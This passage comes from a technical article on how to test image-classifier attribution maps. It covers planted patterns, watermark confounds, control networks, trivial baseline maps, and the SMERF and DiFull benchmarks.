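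The balanced networks performed almost as well when watermarks were present, but they may have been using the watermark's pixels as suppressors, to recover the animal underneath. The measure also ignores the sign of each attribution. If the logo adds 3 to the score for "dog" and the text subtracts 3, the watermark has no overall effect, but both attributions count towards its relative importance.

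The watermark was also only moderately useful to the confounded networks, since a network that used nothing else would have been right 80% of the time. In a trojaned model, the trigger determines the output. The gap between a model that uses the pattern and one that doesn't could be much larger in that case, so the 2% to 3% isn't a reliable estimate for planted-pattern tests in general.

The result is still a serious problem for anyone who reads a bright watermark on a map as proof of what the model learned. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used LRP this way in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Their map highlighted a photographer's watermark in a horse picture, and the watermark was indeed more common in pictures of horses. The Berlin group's results suggest that the map might have looked similar if the watermark had been equally common in both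 classes.

### Scoring the same pattern on a second model

Given these results, the test needs a control in which the tester scores the same pattern on a model for which it is irrelevant. The steps for the harvester photograph would be as follows.

1. Train a second network on the same photographs, with the same yellow squares in the same places, but give every stamped photograph its true label.
2. Check that the square has almost no effect on the second network's class scores, as well as on its answers.
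3. Apply the attribution method to both networks, for the same stamped photographs and the same output, "tench".
4. Score both sets of maps against the reference mask and subtract the second score from the first.

In a hypothetical example, one method puts 80% of its attribution on the square for the trojaned network and 70% for the control. Another method puts 50% there for the trojaned network and 5% for the control. The first method scores higher in an ordinary planted-pattern test, but the second is far better at showing whether a network relies on the square.

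In the watermark study, the balanced networks can serve as the control because the watermark was useless for their task. Integrated gradients gave the watermark 0.85 more attribution than the average pixel on the confounded networks and 0.68 more on the balanced ones. So about 80% of the method's apparent success remained on the control. For the other methods, between 68% and 80% remained.

A network trained without the pattern would be a poor control. Every method in the table gave the watermark more attribution on such networks than on networks that relied on it, so subtracting the control's score would give a negative result. Some of that attribution was probably correct, since an unfamiliar mark can change a network's output.

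An opaque stamp works better for the control than a translucent one, because the network can't recover anything underneath it. The tester should also record the raw size of the scores. If almost nothing in the picture affects the control's output for "tench", its map is faint noise, and a measure that divides by the total score makes that noise look as strong as a real signal.

As another remedy, *Feature salience* recommends designing informative features that blend into the image and match its local and overall statistics. This would reduce the advantage of methods that mark whatever stands out, but a pattern that blends in is also more likely to have look-alikes.

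### The best map that ignores the model

Comparing each method with a map that doesn't use the model is faster than training a second model. Casper's group did this with a blank map and an edge detector. The result depends on which such map the tester chooses. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, argue that a method should have to beat the best such map available.

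They built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews and tested whether an attribution map could justify its classifications. For 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area, they compared the maps with a mask of the area specified for the edit. Their measures included average precision, which is high when the map ranks pixels inside the mask above those outside it, and how often the map's brightest point fell inside the mask.

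| Map | Average precision | Brightest point inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.170 | 7.5% |
| Blob in the centre | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edges | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Region ensemble (the group's own method) | 0.466 | 44.0% |

The region ensemble has almost three times the average precision of random numbers, but it is no better than a blob in the middle of the picture. Occlusion finds the edited area eight times as often as random numbers do, but its brightest point lands inside the mask less often than the edge map's. This is probably because the edited areas tend to be central and have clear outlines.

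Kuturin and colleagues accept a method only if its average advantage over the best trivial map has a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. They took the rule from earlier work on locating objects and predicting eye movements. The best trivial map varies. In a deletion test that blurred the highlighted regions, neither the blob nor the edge map beat random numbers, so random numbers were the baseline. Twelve of the 15 methods passed on edited photographs and eight on fully generated images.

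A method could therefore pass one test and fail the other. Occlusion was among the best in the deletion test, but its average precision was far below the blob's. The masks may partly explain this, because they show where the tool was asked to make changes rather than where it made them. With one of the three tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask.

On planted patterns, the best trivial map can get a perfect score. If the yellow square is always in the bottom right corner, a fixed map of that corner matches the mask exactly without using the image or the model. The fixed map fails if the square is placed at random, but a program that marks the rarest colour in the picture might still find the square every time. No attribution method can beat a perfect score, so comparing methods with the best trivial map becomes useless. The second network solves this problem because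 a map that ignores the model is the same for both networks, so the difference between the two networks' maps is always zero.

### Photographs with evidence to spare

Passing these controls shows only that a method can find a compact pattern. How closely such a pattern resembles natural evidence depends on how much of a photograph a classifier needs. Li and the research team at Oregon State University divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and looked for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the rest of the photograph was hidden. Because 49 squares have about 560 trillion subsets, the team used beam search, which builds sets step by step and keeps only the most promising ones.

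For about 80% of the photographs, 20% of the pixels or fewer were enough. About 30% of the photographs had more than one minimal set when two sets were allowed to share one square.

The first result supports the use of compact patterns, since a classifier can often reach its answer from a small part of a photograph. But it doesn't show that the classifier uses only that part, because the rest of the photograph may contain just as much evidence. Such parts can also be much larger than planted patterns. Nine of the 49 squares cover 18% of the image, compared with 8% for the patches that Casper's group used and less than 1% for the smallest square in the study by Lin and colleagues.

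The number of explanations depends strongly on the definition and the search method. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe a tool called MULTEX, which is not restricted to a grid. It ranks pixels by estimated influence and searches from many starting points for separate regions that each produce the original classification. They compared it with the Oregon team's search on 3,923 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and allowing no overlap between regions.

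| Search and requirement | Photographs with more than one explanation |
|---|---|
| Oregon search, at least 90% of the original confidence | 30% |
| MULTEX, at least 90% of the original confidence | 48% |
| MULTEX, original class still ranked first | 92% |

Some of the extra explanations reveal faults. In a photograph labelled "tennis racket", Chockler and colleagues found two sufficient regions that contained part of the racket and a third that contained part of the player's shorts. The network was slightly more confident in "racket" when shown the shorts region (0.25) than when shown either racket region (about 0.23). A tool that stopped after the first region could have missed this.

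Such redundancy can change which methods work. Occlusion did best in the test by Casper's group, but in a photograph with two regions that are each sufficient on their own, it can give both low scores, as it did under the OR rule. A tool that returns one sufficient region can mark all of a minimal pattern but would show only one of the two regions in the photograph.

A single map can also mislead people. In a user study that Li reports, participants predicted a network's answer when part of a photograph was hidden. Each photograph had several regions that were each sufficient for the network's original answer. Grad-CAM maps did not significantly improve the predictions. Accuracy rose from 57% to 86% with a diagram that showed the sufficient regions and what happened when one or two squares were missing, although participants took 70% longer. An accurate map of one region would not have shown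 them that another could take its place.

### Rules that involve several objects

A tester can make synthetic images more like ordinary ones by giving the model a more complicated rule. Kim and colleagues did this in their SMERF benchmark. Its basic images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random positions: the letter A or B, a 10-by-10-pixel box and a 4-by-4-pixel box.

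They trained networks on seven rules. Two are simple and depend on one object, for example on whether the large box is present. Another requires both boxes. The other four are conditional. In one, if the small box is present, the answer is 1 when the large box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is absent, the answer is 1 when the letter is B and 0 when it is A.

The group checked that the networks had learned these rules by testing every combination of objects, including images that differed in only one object. These tests are much better evidence than overall accuracy, but they cover whole objects and not individual pixels.

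They counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that mattered. On the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the scores even when the rule stayed the same. On the complex rules, every method did worse on average. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image) scored close to the threshold, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further.

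Integrated gradients marked essentially every object, whichever rule the network followed, so a user who didn't know the rule could not have worked it out from the maps. The decline on complex rules also appeared in two larger types of network, AlexNet and VGG-16.

Part of the decline may come from the definition of a correct map. Take the conditional rule and an image with the small box and the letter B. The answer is 0, because the large box is missing. The reference says that a map should mark the small box and avoid the letter. But if the small box were hidden, the letter would make the answer 1, and Shapley values take such cases into account. Suppose the network outputs 0.5 when both objects are hidden, a case that never appeared in its training. The Shapley values are then

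$$\phi_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = 0.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{box}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1) = -0.75$$

In absolute terms, an exact Shapley map puts a quarter of its attribution on an object that should receive none under the reference. It would still pass the threshold here, but a method with a few more errors might not.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Each method's worst-case score fell, leaving all of the scores far below the threshold even on the simple rules. The researchers had expected the plain background to help the methods, and it helps some of them a great deal. With a black reference, integrated gradients cannot assign attribution to a black background, so on an image that contains only the large box, all of its attribution must fall on the box, whatever the network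 has learned. A photographic background removes this advantage.

Training on natural backgrounds may also change the networks. A white box is harder to detect in front of a bright stadium roof, so a network trained on such pictures may use more of the surroundings or respond weakly to other pale rectangles. Natural backgrounds are a fairer test of the methods, but they make it less certain that the planted box marks exactly what the network uses. Both could contribute to the lower scores.

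### Regions that cannot matter

Another approach is to check only whether a map marks parts of the image that cannot affect the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* introduced a test of this kind called DiFull. The tester places several photographs of different classes in a grid and builds the network so that each photograph is connected only to its own output. For the top left photograph's output, any attribution elsewhere in the grid is an error.

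The tester can use this reference without knowing what the network learned, such as whether it recognises a dog by the ears or the legs, or whether either would be enough. Every cell contains a natural photograph, so a method gains no advantage by highlighting whatever is conspicuous. An edge detector applied to a grid of four would put about a quarter of its attribution in the right cell on average.

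Plain gradients and integrated gradients always pass, because changing a disconnected pixel doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM can fail because it gives each internal grid a single weight, so a feature that matters in the top left photograph can also be highlighted where it appears in the other three. RISE scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that leave it visible, so disconnected pixels get the average output instead of zero. This uniform background is a problem only if someone reads any nonzero score as a sign that the pixel matters.

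DiFull can reveal attribution that is certainly wrong, but a perfect score doesn't show that the attribution inside the correct cell is accurate. A method could get a perfect score by marking random pixels of the top left photograph.

### Do the results carry over?

Kim and colleagues suggest that their benchmark gives a rough, optimistic upper bound on how well a method does in more complicated real scenes, because synthetic images remove most of the difficulties. The background is plain, the objects are few and the tester knows the rule. If a method can't identify a white box under these conditions, a doctor has little reason to trust it on an X-ray, where the evidence is fainter and nobody can check the map.

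A clear failure on a planted pattern refutes the general claim that a method shows what a model relied on, because that claim covers every model and image. A narrower claim may still be true. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to outline a box of 4 by 4 pixels, but it may still show correctly that a network used the dog in the left half of a photograph and not the sofa in the right half. A score on tiny patterns may therefore underestimate how well the method works on large objects.

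Success carries over less reliably than failure. In SMERF, one version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed on all the tested combinations of objects for both simple rules. But it failed on at least one combination for every complex rule, even though the images contained the same objects on the same black background. If changing the rule can make a method fail, switching to photographs could too. Budding and colleagues found, using artificial lesions, that the background can also change how methods rank.

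The best argument for relying on a good score is that users have no right answer to check against for their own images and still have to choose a method. If a method marks a pattern at random positions on varied backgrounds, and stops marking it on a network that ignores it, it has passed a test that edge detectors and colour filters cannot pass. That supports trusting it on similar marks. A hospital worried about timestamps would learn more by planting timestamps on its own X-rays than from a benchmark of yellow squares on holiday photographs. The result would still come from a network trained for the test, and it would give little evidence of how well the method marks faint or scattered signs of disease.

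### When the model is at fault

A low score can come from a model that doesn't behave as the tester assumed, as well as from a poor explanation. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the blame problem, and argues that it affects most ways of evaluating explanations, including those that use synthetic data. The exception is a model simple enough for the tester to read the right answer directly from it.

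One of the paper's examples is a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Suppose LIME correctly marks the bird's body, and the tester blanks out those pixels. If the network still gives the same label, a deletion test counts that against LIME. Akhavan Rahnama blames the network for a wrong prediction on the altered picture. But the rest of the photograph may contain enough evidence for the label, in which case neither LIME nor the network made a mistake, and the test failed to allow for redundant evidence.

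A planted-pattern test has the same problem when the network uses only part of the pattern or responds to a look-alike, and can have it when the output hardly varies. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues examined called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and none of the methods showed an advantage over random numbers on it. Most of the same methods did show an advantage on the detector they finally chose. The failure on the first detector is little evidence about the methods, because that detector barely responded to the edits the methods were supposed to find.

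The tester can rule out many of these explanations by stamping altered versions of the pattern and recording the class scores. No such check is needed if a method marks a disconnected photograph in DiFull. The model can't be the cause of that failure, because nothing in the photograph could have reached the output.
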